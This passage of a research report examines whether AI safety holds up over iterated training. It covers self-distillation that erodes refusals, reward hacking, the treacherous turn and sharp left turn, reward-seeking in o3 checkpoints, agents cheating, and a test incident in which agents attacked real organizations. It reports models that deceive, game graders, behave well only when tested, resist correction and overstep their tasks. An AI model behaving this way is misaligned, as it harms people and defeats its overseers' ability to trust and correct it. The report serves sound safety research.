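The successful forecasts also concern only one ability, induction, in two-layer models trained on artificial languages. Howe checked larger public models, with up to about a billion weights, and found that the precursor came before the ability in all three families. But the five Pythia models among them gained the ability at the same point in training, so comparing them couldn't reveal whether the precursor predicts differences between runs. Induction is also one of the few abilities whose precursor researchers already knew. For most abilities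 that worry developers, someone would first have to find a precursor.

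## Safety drift in models trained on their own output

To test whether a small loss of safety grows from one model to the next, researchers have repeatedly trained language models on answers or feedback that the models produced themselves. In some of these loops, the models lost most of their safety training within a few hundred updates. In others they kept it, and the outcome often depended on whether some part of the loop stayed fixed.

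### A small error added in every round

The earlier flattery example started with a deviation and multiplied it in each round. Real training also adds new errors. Let d_n be the share of harmful requests that the model answers after round n although the original model would have refused them. If each round multiplies the old deviation by the loop gain g and adds a new error b, then

d_(n+1) = g · d_n + b

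If b = 0.01 and the first model has no deviation, then with g = 0.8 the deviation levels off at b/(1 − g), or 0.05, where each round removes as much as it adds. With g = 1.3, the deviation never levels off. It grows until the formula breaks down, because the deviation is a share and cannot exceed 1.

| Rounds | Deviation at g = 0.8 | Deviation at g = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
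| 3 | 0.024 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.090 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.43 |

After three rounds, a test with 440 harmful requests would show about 11 extra answers in the first loop and 18 in the second. Chance typically moves such counts by three or four, so a developer who ran only one test could easily confuse the two loops. After five rounds, the counts are about 15 and 40, which are hard to confuse. Estimating the gain from a few noisy rounds is difficult, but it quickly gets easier if the developer can wait for more rounds.

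A gain below 1 doesn't guarantee safety either. At g = 0.95 the deviation also levels off, but at 0.20.

### Losing refusals by training on safe answers

A model can lose most of its refusals by training only on its own answers, even when all of those answers are safe at the start, as Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang found in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026). In self-distillation, one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a prompt and an extra piece of text, the cue. The student sees only the prompt and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. Developers use this method to make a model behave as if it had seen a useful cue, even when the cue is absent. In this study, the updated student also became the next teacher, which made the procedure a small iterated training loop.

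The training set had only 20 harmful prompts, and the original models refused or safely answered all of them. The cue was a phrase such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". Before training, adding either phrase to a prompt did not make the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The researchers then tested the trained models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 other harmful requests.

When the teacher wrote the training answers, compliance with the cue "Excellent" rose from 31% to 97% in the open model Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 14B, also an open model. When the student wrote the answers and the teacher only supplied the probabilities, compliance rose less, to between 47% and 57%. The trained models did as well as before on school math and on following instructions, so a developer who tested only their abilities would have missed the rise in compliance.

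Compliance did not rise in any of three controls. Using the cue "Do not help with my request" left it about the same or lowered it. In the other two controls, the researchers either kept the original model as the teacher throughout or trained the model on its 20 original safe answers. So the harm required a teacher that changed along with the student. An inspector who checked only the starting model, the prompts, the cue and the first answers would have missed the harm.

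Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly shifts the probabilities of the first few words of an answer. The student copies this shift and becomes the next teacher, and the cue then shifts the probabilities again. Safety training mostly affects those first words, which decide whether an answer begins as a refusal. The trained models differed from the original mainly in the first few words, which supports this explanation.

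A made-up example shows how such a process can be hard to notice at first. Suppose the odds that an answer begins with compliance start at 1 to 1,000, and each update multiplies them by 1.2. The chance of compliance is then 0.6% after ten updates, 4% after twenty, 19% after thirty and 60% after forty. Most of the increase comes after the twentieth update, even though every update multiplies the odds by the same amount.

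The explanation would also account for the effect of size, because larger models respond more strongly to extra text. Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, the smallest became slightly safer and the larger ones became much more compliant. The trend flattened in the largest models, probably because they ended close to the maximum. Compliance on SORRY-Bench rose by 66 percentage points in the 14-billion-weight model and 64 in the 32-billion-weight one.

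In a more realistic version, another language model played a friendly user who accepted refusals and gave positive feedback. Compliance in Qwen3 14B still rose from 31% to as much as 64%. One weakness of this setup is that the simulated user praises every answer, including the first harmful one.

Ordinary data seem less dangerous. Random harmless prompts did not cause the problem on their own, although some chosen specially did. When 15 of the 20 training prompts were random harmless ones, compliance rose above 70% in three of four cases and fell from 31% to 14% in the other.

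The study is also limited to two model families, and its explanation is still a hypothesis. The researchers reported each model at the point where its misalignment peaked on a separate set of questions, before its answers became gibberish, so the results show how far the drift can go rather than how far it usually goes. Each "round" was a single update to the weights, and the two main results took only about 80 to 120 updates. A company would probably test a new model before building a successor from it, and a safety test would have caught a change this large.

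### Loops that lose safety early

When a loop trains for a skill, safety can fall fastest at the start. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, trained three small models on reasoning problems the models generated themselves. The models initially refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests. Their refusal rates fell by 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps and reached 70% to 75% by step 500. One model continued to step 5,000, where it refused 61%.

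This is a favorable case for early testing, because most of the damage came early enough for a developer to notice. But refusals kept falling slowly after the apparent plateau at step 500.

Safety can decline even when the training data isn't harmful. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examined one of the same training methods, in which a model sets itself problems and learns from solving them. The model behaved safely in 63.5% of tests after this self-play, but in only 52.25% after plain fine-tuning on self-generated problems and solutions. Plain fine-tuning did no harm in the self-distillation study, where the model trained on its own refusals. Training on an unrelated task seems to overwrite safety training that practice at refusing would maintain.

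Liu and colleagues also found a way to keep the refusal rate high. They identified a set of internal features, less than 2% of the total, that contribute to refusals in the original model. During training, they penalized changes to these features only. The refusal rate stayed above 95% even after 5,000 steps, and the model's ability score was nearly the same as without the penalty (45.4% against 45.8%).

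This is good evidence that a model trained in a loop can gain skill and still refuse harmful requests. It is weaker evidence about safety in general, because the method protects features linked to refusals and the test also measures refusals. For example, a model could keep refusing harmful requests while becoming less honest. The protection also makes the model refuse some harmless requests. At the recommended setting, that rate stayed below 18%, but a rate near that limit would make a model frustrating to use.

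### Traits that fade when each model starts afresh

The best evidence against steady compounding comes from *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026), a study of traits that a model already has. The researchers gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and general misalignment. Each model then wrote training data for the next.

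In the main imitation experiments, every successor started from the same original model and learned only by imitating its predecessor's text. The trait usually stayed level or faded. When the text consisted of documents, the trait grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale by the fourth cycle or later in only 12 of 270 trials. With chat answers, growth was fragile. In one case, using 26 examples instead of 24 to create the trait turned growth into decay. In another, none of ten repeats with new random seeds reproduced the growth.

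Preference training, which makes a preferred answer more likely and a rejected one less likely, gave a different result. In each cycle, Roe and colleagues treated the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected. Traits grew under a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme, when each model continued from its predecessor's weights, but the growth mostly disappeared when each model restarted from the original weights.

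Their explanation is that each copy tends to lose some of the trait because imitation is imperfect. By contrast, training a model to be more like its predecessor and less like the original pushes it in the same direction every time. A company that keeps updating one model on user ratings could create a similar push if users consistently prefer flattering answers.

Growth often damaged the text as well. One optimistic model ended up answering almost entirely in emojis, which any developer would notice. Roe and colleagues see such visible damage as a natural defense, but it is unreliable because models in the continual preference training stayed mostly coherent, and the self-distilled models that complied with harmful requests were still good at math.

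The experiments used small data sets and only 12 test questions per trait. They also reset more than a company could, because a company's training loop would still contain code, data and tests from earlier models.

### Model collapse and what followed

Concern about self-training became widespread with model collapse, the loss of quality and variety in models trained on the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2024. Sampling alone can cause it, even without bad intent or a faulty reward.

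Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand words of the original text, and each model learns word frequencies from 1,000 words written by its predecessor. The chance that the word is missing from the first sample is 0.999^1000, or 37%. A model that never saw the word never writes it, so the loss is permanent. After ten generations, the word has about an 84% chance of being gone. A word that makes up a tenth of the text will still be common, so average measures of quality may show little change.

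When models train on their own output, a loop gain below 1 is harmful because it makes variety fade. Safe behavior in rare situations might disappear in the same way, and a test of only common situations wouldn't detect the loss.

According to Roe and colleagues, two other groups showed in 2024 that mixing real data with synthetic data can prevent collapse. In the word example, a lost word can return if every generation's training data includes the original text. More recent studies found that training on a model's own output can even improve quality under certain conditions. Collapse is still a risk when the loop gets no outside input, and the self-distilled models produced gibberish after long enough training.

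### Training repeatedly against a learned reward

Many loops depend on a reward model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains to get high scores from it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual problem, called reward over-optimization. Training nearly always raises the score, but people find the answers better only at first, and then quality often falls.

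The early improvement is misleading because the answers really do get better at first. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that high scores go with good answers early in training. Strong optimization then pushes the language model toward unusual answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, and superficial features begin to determine the score.

In experiments on counseling and creative writing, the reward score kept rising while quality on a separate benchmark began to fall, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026). Adding penalties that changed during training kept quality improving for much longer. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) found the same gap in AI agents that repeatedly revise code to raise a test score, by comparing the score the agents could see with their performance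 on hidden tasks. The rate of reward hacking, in which the visible score improves without a real gain, rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100, so a developer who checked only the first 10 steps would have underestimated the later rate by about half.

Repeating the whole process with new feedback can reduce over-optimization. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds, each with new comparisons of the latest model's answers and a newly trained reward model. Over-optimization shrank from round to round, but the gains slowed after the third, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth. Keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked best.

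As with traits, the starting point mattered. Language models that restarted from the same initial version in every round were the most robust. Those that continued from the previous round's version often failed to recover from over-optimization, even with a better reward model. However, restarting discards useful learning along with the faults.

Wolf and colleagues used small models, with a larger reward model in place of human judges. The reward model never changed, so every round added information about the same standard. If each model instead judged its successor, the standard could drift, and new comparisons might not correct errors.

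### An index for drift

Instead of waiting for a safety test to fail, a developer could measure how far a model has moved from its starting behavior. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose an index that compares current answers with the original ones:

drift = 0.38 · meaning + 0.29 · distribution + 0.21 · structure + 0.12 · vocabulary

Each of the four parts ranges from 0 to 1. The first measures how far the meaning of an answer has moved, using numerical representations of the text. The second compares recent answers as a group with the original group. Of the other two, one covers layout, such as length and lists, and the other covers word frequencies. Sahoo and colleagues set the weights and an alarm threshold of 0.44 using 18 practice tasks with three cycles each.

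The loop stops after 20 cycles, or earlier if the index passes the threshold, the answers break the task's constraints badly enough, quality seems likely to fall back, or quality has barely changed for three cycles.

On 189 tasks, quality rose by 18% for code, 17% for math and 4% for truthfulness. Average drift was between 0.32 and 0.35 and leveled off after three to five cycles. All 170 constraint violations came from the truthfulness tasks, and just over half were fabrications. Sahoo and colleagues also report that early cycles produced large gains in quality with little drift. By the second or third cycle, the gain per unit of drift had fallen from nearly 1 to between 0.6 and 0.7, where it stayed.

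The evidence for that pattern is weak, though it would matter to anyone extrapolating from early rounds. Dividing the average quality gain by the average drift gives 0.38 for code and 0.07 for truthfulness, but the paper reports these ratios as 0.67 and 0.60. It also gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. No comparison was run without the safeguards, so the low drift can't be attributed to them. The cycles also appear to consist of prompts asking the model to improve its answer, with no change to its weights, which makes them a poor stand-in for training a successor.

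The index also measures change, good or bad. Suppose a model's rewritten answer scores 0.1 for meaning, 0.4 for distribution, 0.6 for structure and 0.5 for vocabulary. The total is 0.34, about the average in the study, although the meaning has hardly changed. Conversely, the meaning score can contribute at most 0.38 to the total, so a change in meaning alone cannot trigger the alarm.

The theory in the paper has the same form as the compounding example. If L is the gain and μ is the average improvement in quality per cycle, drift follows

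drift after the next cycle ≈ L · drift + L · μ

and levels off at Lμ/(1 − L) when L is below 1. If this is right, a loop that improves faster settles at a higher level of drift, even when its gain is the same. Sahoo and colleagues assume this relation and do not derive it from their measurements.

### Whether a loop can correct itself

Some loops provably have a gain below 1, though not always for the quantity that matters. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyzed a loop in which a model scores its own answers and trains on those scores. Let κ be the average of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives to its own favorite answer. A large κ means an unsure model. Under their assumptions, after T rounds

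κ_T ≤ U + q^T · (κ_0 − U)

where U is a fixed level and q is below 1. The influence of a poor starting model therefore fades by a constant factor per round. But the model's score for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it gives that answer, so the loop rewards confidence. A model that is confident in harmful answers satisfies the theorem just as well as one that is confident in safe ones.

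Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a broader argument in his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*. A corrigible system helps its overseers notice and fix its mistakes, and doesn't resist correction. He reasoned that if such a system is slightly flawed, it will tend to help people find the flaw, and if it helps build a successor, it will try to make one that people can correct. Each generation should then be at least as corrigible as the last. Christiano concluded that corrigibility has a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that a loop that starts close enough to corrigibility will move closer to it. This amounts to a gain below 1 for small deviations, so they shrink with each generation.

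The size of the basin and the rate of new errors both matter. For illustration, let the gain depend on the deviation, g = 0.7 + d, so that deviations below 0.3 shrink and larger ones grow. Each round then removes d(0.3 − d), which is at most 0.0225. If training adds 0.02 per round, a loop that starts with no deviation settles at 0.1. If training adds 0.023, it adds more than correction removes at every deviation, and the deviation grows without limit. This is the same kind of fold as in the lake model, so a loop that corrects itself can stop doing so after a small increase in new errors.

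Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, doubts that the basin exists. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he argues that corrigibility conflicts with how a capable goal-directed system reasons, because being shut down or altered would usually prevent it from achieving its goal. If so, training that makes a system better at pursuing goals also pushes it away from corrigibility. Christiano assumes that the system's main aim is to help its overseers, in which case accepting correction serves that aim. The dispute is therefore partly about whether training can produce a system with that aim.

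Another objection is that correction works only on faults that someone can recognize. If a model is wrong about what counts as a mistake, it could miss those mistakes when it searches for them. A model that behaves well only when tested could also appear to be inside the basin when it isn't.

A model trained on its own output has many traits, and one that drifts badly is enough to make it unsafe. If 100 traits start with equal deviations, and each round multiplies the deviation by 0.8 in 99 of them and by 1.3 in the other, then after ten rounds the 99 deviations are about a tenth of their starting size and the other is almost 14 times as large. The average over all 100 would still fall for the first several rounds.

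The self-distillation results are only indirect evidence about Christiano's argument. The models refused harmful requests at first, but nobody asked them to examine their training or gave them a way to object to it. The results show that safe behavior at the start doesn't correct errors by itself. Testing the argument would require a loop in which models can inspect their successors and repair a fault that researchers introduced on purpose.

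## When good behavior depends on the test or on limited ability

A language model receives its safety test as text and may behave differently when the text looks like a test, so even a well-designed test can give misleading results. The drift in self-trained models did not depend on the models reacting to the test, and a better test could have revealed it.

Let u be how often a model misbehaves when it doesn't think anyone is testing it, and let a be the share of tests that it recognizes. If it always behaves well in a test it recognizes, then

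misbehavior seen in tests = (1 − a) · u

Suppose u is 10%. A model that recognizes a fifth of its tests misbehaves in 8% of them. If it comes to recognize four fifths, the measured rate falls to 2%, but the model is just as dangerous in real use, assuming it never mistakes real use for a test.

### Keeping whatever passes

A training loop can come to favor models that pass tests over models that are safe, even if no model plans anything. Tests cover only part of the behavior that matters, so a change to training can raise the score by making the model safer or by only teaching it what the tests accept. Developers keep the changes that raise the score, so both kinds carry over into the next round.

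Suppose a loop repairs one fault per round, and each repair that passes the tests has an 80% chance of being real. The chance that ten repairs are all real is 0.8^10, or 11%. The early record would show faults appearing and then disappearing whether or not every repair was real.

Developers have begun to automate this kind of repair. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained models to score better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure, such as privacy violations. Scores improved for all ten without reducing the models' abilities. How much safer those models are depends on how well the benchmarks represent the failures. Using several benchmarks for each failure helps, and Claude used three for privacy.

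Developers can also keep some tests out of the loop entirely. A repair that merely fits the other tests will probably fail these, so they are a good way to catch narrow overfitting. They work less well against a model that has learned to recognize tests in general or to work out what any grader rewards, because that skill also works on tests it has never seen.

### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more deliberate version, which he called the treacherous turn, in *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose an AI system has a goal that its developers would reject, understands that they would shut it down or retrain it if they found out, and can judge whether it is strong enough to resist them. While it is weak, cooperating serves its goal better than open conflict, so it behaves well until it is strong enough to resist.

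The safety record before a treacherous turn could be excellent. Bostrom imagined years in which smarter systems, such as driverless vehicles, have fewer accidents, until people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. The trend would be real because more intelligence corrects the poor judgment that caused those accidents, but it doesn't correct a bad goal.

A simple calculation shows why the change could be abrupt. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, G what the system gains if it does, and C what it loses if it fails. An attempt pays when pG > (1 − p)C, which means

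p > C/(C + G)

If failure is nine times as bad for a system as success is good, misbehaving is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 90%. A system whose chance starts at 10% and rises by ten percentage points per round has no incentive to misbehave in the first eight rounds.

Many people who expect gradual progress reply that weaker systems will misjudge their chances and make clumsy attempts, so developers will see small failures first. Whether that happens depends on how badly the systems misjudge. The table uses 1,000 opportunities per round and a typical error of either ten or three points in the systems' estimates of p. It includes only failed attempts, since developers may not notice the successful ones.

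| Round | True chance of success | Failed attempts, errors of 10 points | Failed attempts, errors of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 7 | 70% | 7 | 0 |
| 8 | 80% | 32 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 90% | 50 | 50 |

Developers get a clear warning two rounds ahead with the larger errors, but with the smaller ones they will probably see nothing until round 9, when the system makes about 500 attempts and 450 of them succeed.

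So far, clumsy attempts have been common. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the evaluation group METR, includes 25 incidents in which an agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. In five incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitors or erased the evidence from their logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. This supports the gradual view, although a catalogue can contain only incidents that someone discovered. Developers also have to respond well to such warnings. Training a model until the clumsy attempts stop may remove the bad goal, or it may teach the model to judge its chances better.

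Bostrom also described a treacherous turn that involves no pretense. A system whose goal is to please its sponsor might do useful work while that is the only way it knows to do so. If it later becomes able to manipulate the sponsor's brain directly, that may satisfy the goal better. Developers would find no hidden plan in the early rounds because the system wouldn't have one yet.

### The sharp left turn

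Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a related argument in a 2022 essay, *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will quickly extend to many new areas. Good reasoning works in every area, and failed predictions correct mistakes about how the world works, as when a bridge built on bad physics falls down. Nothing similar corrects a wrong goal, because a system can pursue one very competently without making a false prediction. Soares therefore thinks that abilities will generalize further than good aims, and that whatever made the weaker system behave well will stop working. He calls this the sharp left turn.

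His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who left many descendants, yet once people became capable enough, they invented contraception.

In this case, the early good behavior would be genuine. The system's aims would work well in familiar situations, and an inspector who could read all its thoughts would find no deception. Its record would resemble that of T2 Laboratories, whose 110 laboratory batches all stayed below the temperature at which the second reaction began.

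Quintin Pope replied in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that human abilities took off because people began to pass on what they had learned, whereas earlier most of it was lost when each individual died. AI training has no comparable loss to fix, since AI systems already learn from humanity's accumulated text. This is a strong objection to the analogy with evolution, but it doesn't settle whether aims generalize as well as abilities. Pope also accepts that AI systems doing AI research could speed up progress, which is what an iterated training loop is for.

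Gradual progress is also more reassuring here than against a treacherous turn. If each round extends a model's abilities only slightly, the model will still be fairly weak when it first meets situations in which its aims fail, and it will have no reason to hide the failure. A developer who raises capability in small steps and tests each new area has a good chance of noticing, but would lose that advantage by taking large steps.

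### A training run that increasingly favored its grader

Researchers can't yet observe a treacherous turn, but they can measure reward seeking, a simpler way in which good behavior may depend on the test. A reward-seeking model does what it believes will be rewarded by whatever grades its answers. When the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves just like one that aims to do what they intend, so researchers can't tell the two apart from test scores alone.

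Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking by changing what models believe. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor. If a model seeks the grader's reward, its two copies should behave differently.

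The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a single reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

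The later version could be very honest, but mostly when it believed honesty earned reward. Testing only the earlier version would have suggested that this belief had a modest effect on honesty.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users or leadership. Their preferences changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, so a growing tendency to believe the documents doesn't fully explain the trend. The researchers also deliberately trained three models to please the grader, users or leadership, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

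The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others, and it comes from one run. The versions also lacked the safety training that a released model would get. But Højmark and colleagues doubt that such training reliably removes reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the safety grader rewards will score highly, leaving nothing to correct. They instilled the beliefs through training because a capable model may treat a preference stated in the prompt as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 did so and sided with the user.

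Motives other than reward-seeking could also produce good scores. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motives are at least about as plausible and carry different risks, so a model that shows little reward-seeking could still be behaving well for the wrong reasons.

### How training spreads traits that nobody rewards

Why would reward-seeking grow during a run if nobody asked for it? Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, answer with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be how strongly an answer shows some trait, and T the average of s over all the model's answers. One training update multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor w. These factors average 1, because the probabilities must still add up to 1. The new average of the trait is the average of w · s, so

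change in T = average(w · s) − average(s) = Cov(w, s)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers that show the trait tend to gain probability. This is the selection part of the Price equation. (A second part covers traits inside the model, for which the same answer can score differently after an update.) A trait can therefore spread without earning any reward itself, as long as it tends to appear in answers that do.

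For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance is p(1 − p) · (w₁ − w₀), where p is the share of answers with the trait, and w₁ and w₀ are the average factors for answers with and without it. If w₁ − w₀ is 0.1, one update raises p by 0.1 percentage points when p is 1%, but by 2.5 points when p is 50%. The same pressure has little visible effect while the trait is rare, which makes the early record look reassuring.

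Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small model that learned multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Each question had four options, so copying a suggestion that was right half the time beat guessing. After 100 updates, models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The equation closely tracked this change.

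Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organizations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, provides a broader framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes mathematically how different training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can measure those pressures. One prediction is that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

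A simplified example with 20 blocks of training shows why. Each block doubles the weight of every strategy that succeeds in it. A habit suited to one task succeeds only on that task, while reward-seeking, or working out what the grader wants, succeeds on all of them. At the start, reward-seeking has one ten-thousandth of the weight of each habit.

| Number of tasks sharing the 20 blocks | Doublings for reward-seeking | Doublings for each habit | Final odds, reward-seeking to habit |
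|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1 to 10,000 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 1 to 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 1 | 52 to 1 |

With 20 tasks, the model would use reward-seeking on an unfamiliar task 0.3% of the time after five blocks, 9% after ten and 77% after fifteen. This change would not show up in the score, because both strategies succeed. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough extra variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out rarer.

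Variety in training environments can also favor a general aim of doing what the developers intend, because that aim works in every environment as long as the graders reward it. When a grader makes mistakes, reward-seeking scores higher. The outcome therefore depends partly on which strategy is more common at the start and partly on how good the graders are. In a loop where each model grades its successor, both can change between rounds.

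### Fewer attacks and more mentions of testing

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, found that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organizations outside the test. This happened in 10 of 122 runs across several models, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 to Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total.

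AISI (2026) later studied the behavior in simulated versions of the test, where newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but their output mentioned being tested more often. In the formula at the start of this section, the newer models might have a lower u, a higher a, or both. For example, a fall in attacks from 20% of runs to 5% could mean that the model became four times safer, or that it went from recognizing no tests to recognizing three quarters of them. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

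A model can notice a test without mentioning it, so comparing only runs in which the model didn't mention a test doesn't rule out that it noticed one. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic result in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

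It can also be a mistake to dismiss a model's good behavior because it mentions a test, since what it says about the test may not affect what it does. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. If newer models' remarks about testing are equally unreliable, those models may really have improved.

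Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning suggests that it thinks the situation is simulated. An attack in a supposed simulation still shows that the model will attack under some conditions. Good behavior there deserves less weight, since the model may be holding back only because it expects someone to check.

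### Limited ability or good aims

A clean record can also mean that a model couldn't have done serious harm if it had tried. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues separately that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It supports the second claim partly by citing experience with earlier Anthropic models, which is an inference from early rounds to later ones. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

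Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this case for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly lightweight and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication but redacted nothing.

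It matters why a risk is low, because some reasons last longer than others. Suppose one developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model would attempt serious harm and a 1% chance that an attempt would succeed. Another puts these chances at 0.4% and 50%. Both estimate a risk of 0.2%, and both probably have clean records. If the next model in each loop has the same aims but a 60% chance of succeeding, the first developer's risk rises to 12% and the second's to only 0.24%.

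One advantage of relying on limited ability for safety is that people can test ability more directly than aims. A model that fails a task after a serious attempt has shown a real limit, but testers must make sure it wasn't underperforming on purpose, and they need tasks hard enough to find the limit. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved, and METR could not establish an upper bound on its abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

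The safety margin from limited ability seems to be shrinking. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had raised its own rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). When a safety case depends on limited ability, every increase in capability weakens the evidence for safety, even if nothing has gone wrong.

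### Whether one model's good result predicts another's

A clean record would be more useful if models with similar training behaved similarly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security startup Gray Swan, provides a rough check of this by measuring how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
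| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Assuming that the other four models cheated at Astra's rate would have underestimated their cheating by a factor of 5 to 79. Knowing the developer doesn't help much to predict a model's cheating either, since one Google model cheated almost eight times as often as the other. The table exaggerates the typical difference between models because it includes both ends of the ranking. The two Google models also belong to different generations, so comparing them can't show how much a model differs from its immediate successor.

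Some of the differences may come from measurement. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its counts of cheating reflect what its detection tool found and are not absolute claims about any model's behavior. A model might also cheat less when it recognizes a scenario as a test than it does in ordinary work.

But different kinds of tests show that models vary widely. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in the AISI incident. Results can also change quickly within one company. Højmark and colleagues cite a METR evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same agent setup. Within months, OpenAI's Astra had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's ranking. The two tests differ too much to measure the improvement, but a forecast for Astra based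 on Sol's record would probably have been far too pessimistic. A forecast can just as easily be too optimistic, so a developer has to test each new model instead of relying on its predecessor's result.

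## Which warning statistics work for an automated training loop

Testing each new model shows how that model behaves, but a developer also wants to know whether later rounds are likely to produce unsafe models. Research on reactors, lakes and neural networks suggests eight statistics that might give early warning. Statistics that need a long, uniform record are poorly suited to a training loop, which has few rounds that are rarely alike. But a developer can copy a model and run experiments on the copy, which isn't possible with a lake.

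| Statistic | What it assumes | Data it needs | Value in a training loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance and autocorrelation between rounds | Slow change, steady noise, the same procedure throughout | Dozens of rounds at least | Very low |
| Recovery after a small deliberate disturbance | The disturbance resembles what could really go wrong | Spare copies of the model | Moderate |
| Loop gain in parallel side loops | Side loops behave like the main loop | Around 16 short side loops per trait | High, for traits that someone thought to test |
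| Acceleration of a score | A smooth curve with very little noise | Three or more extremely precise readings | Low |
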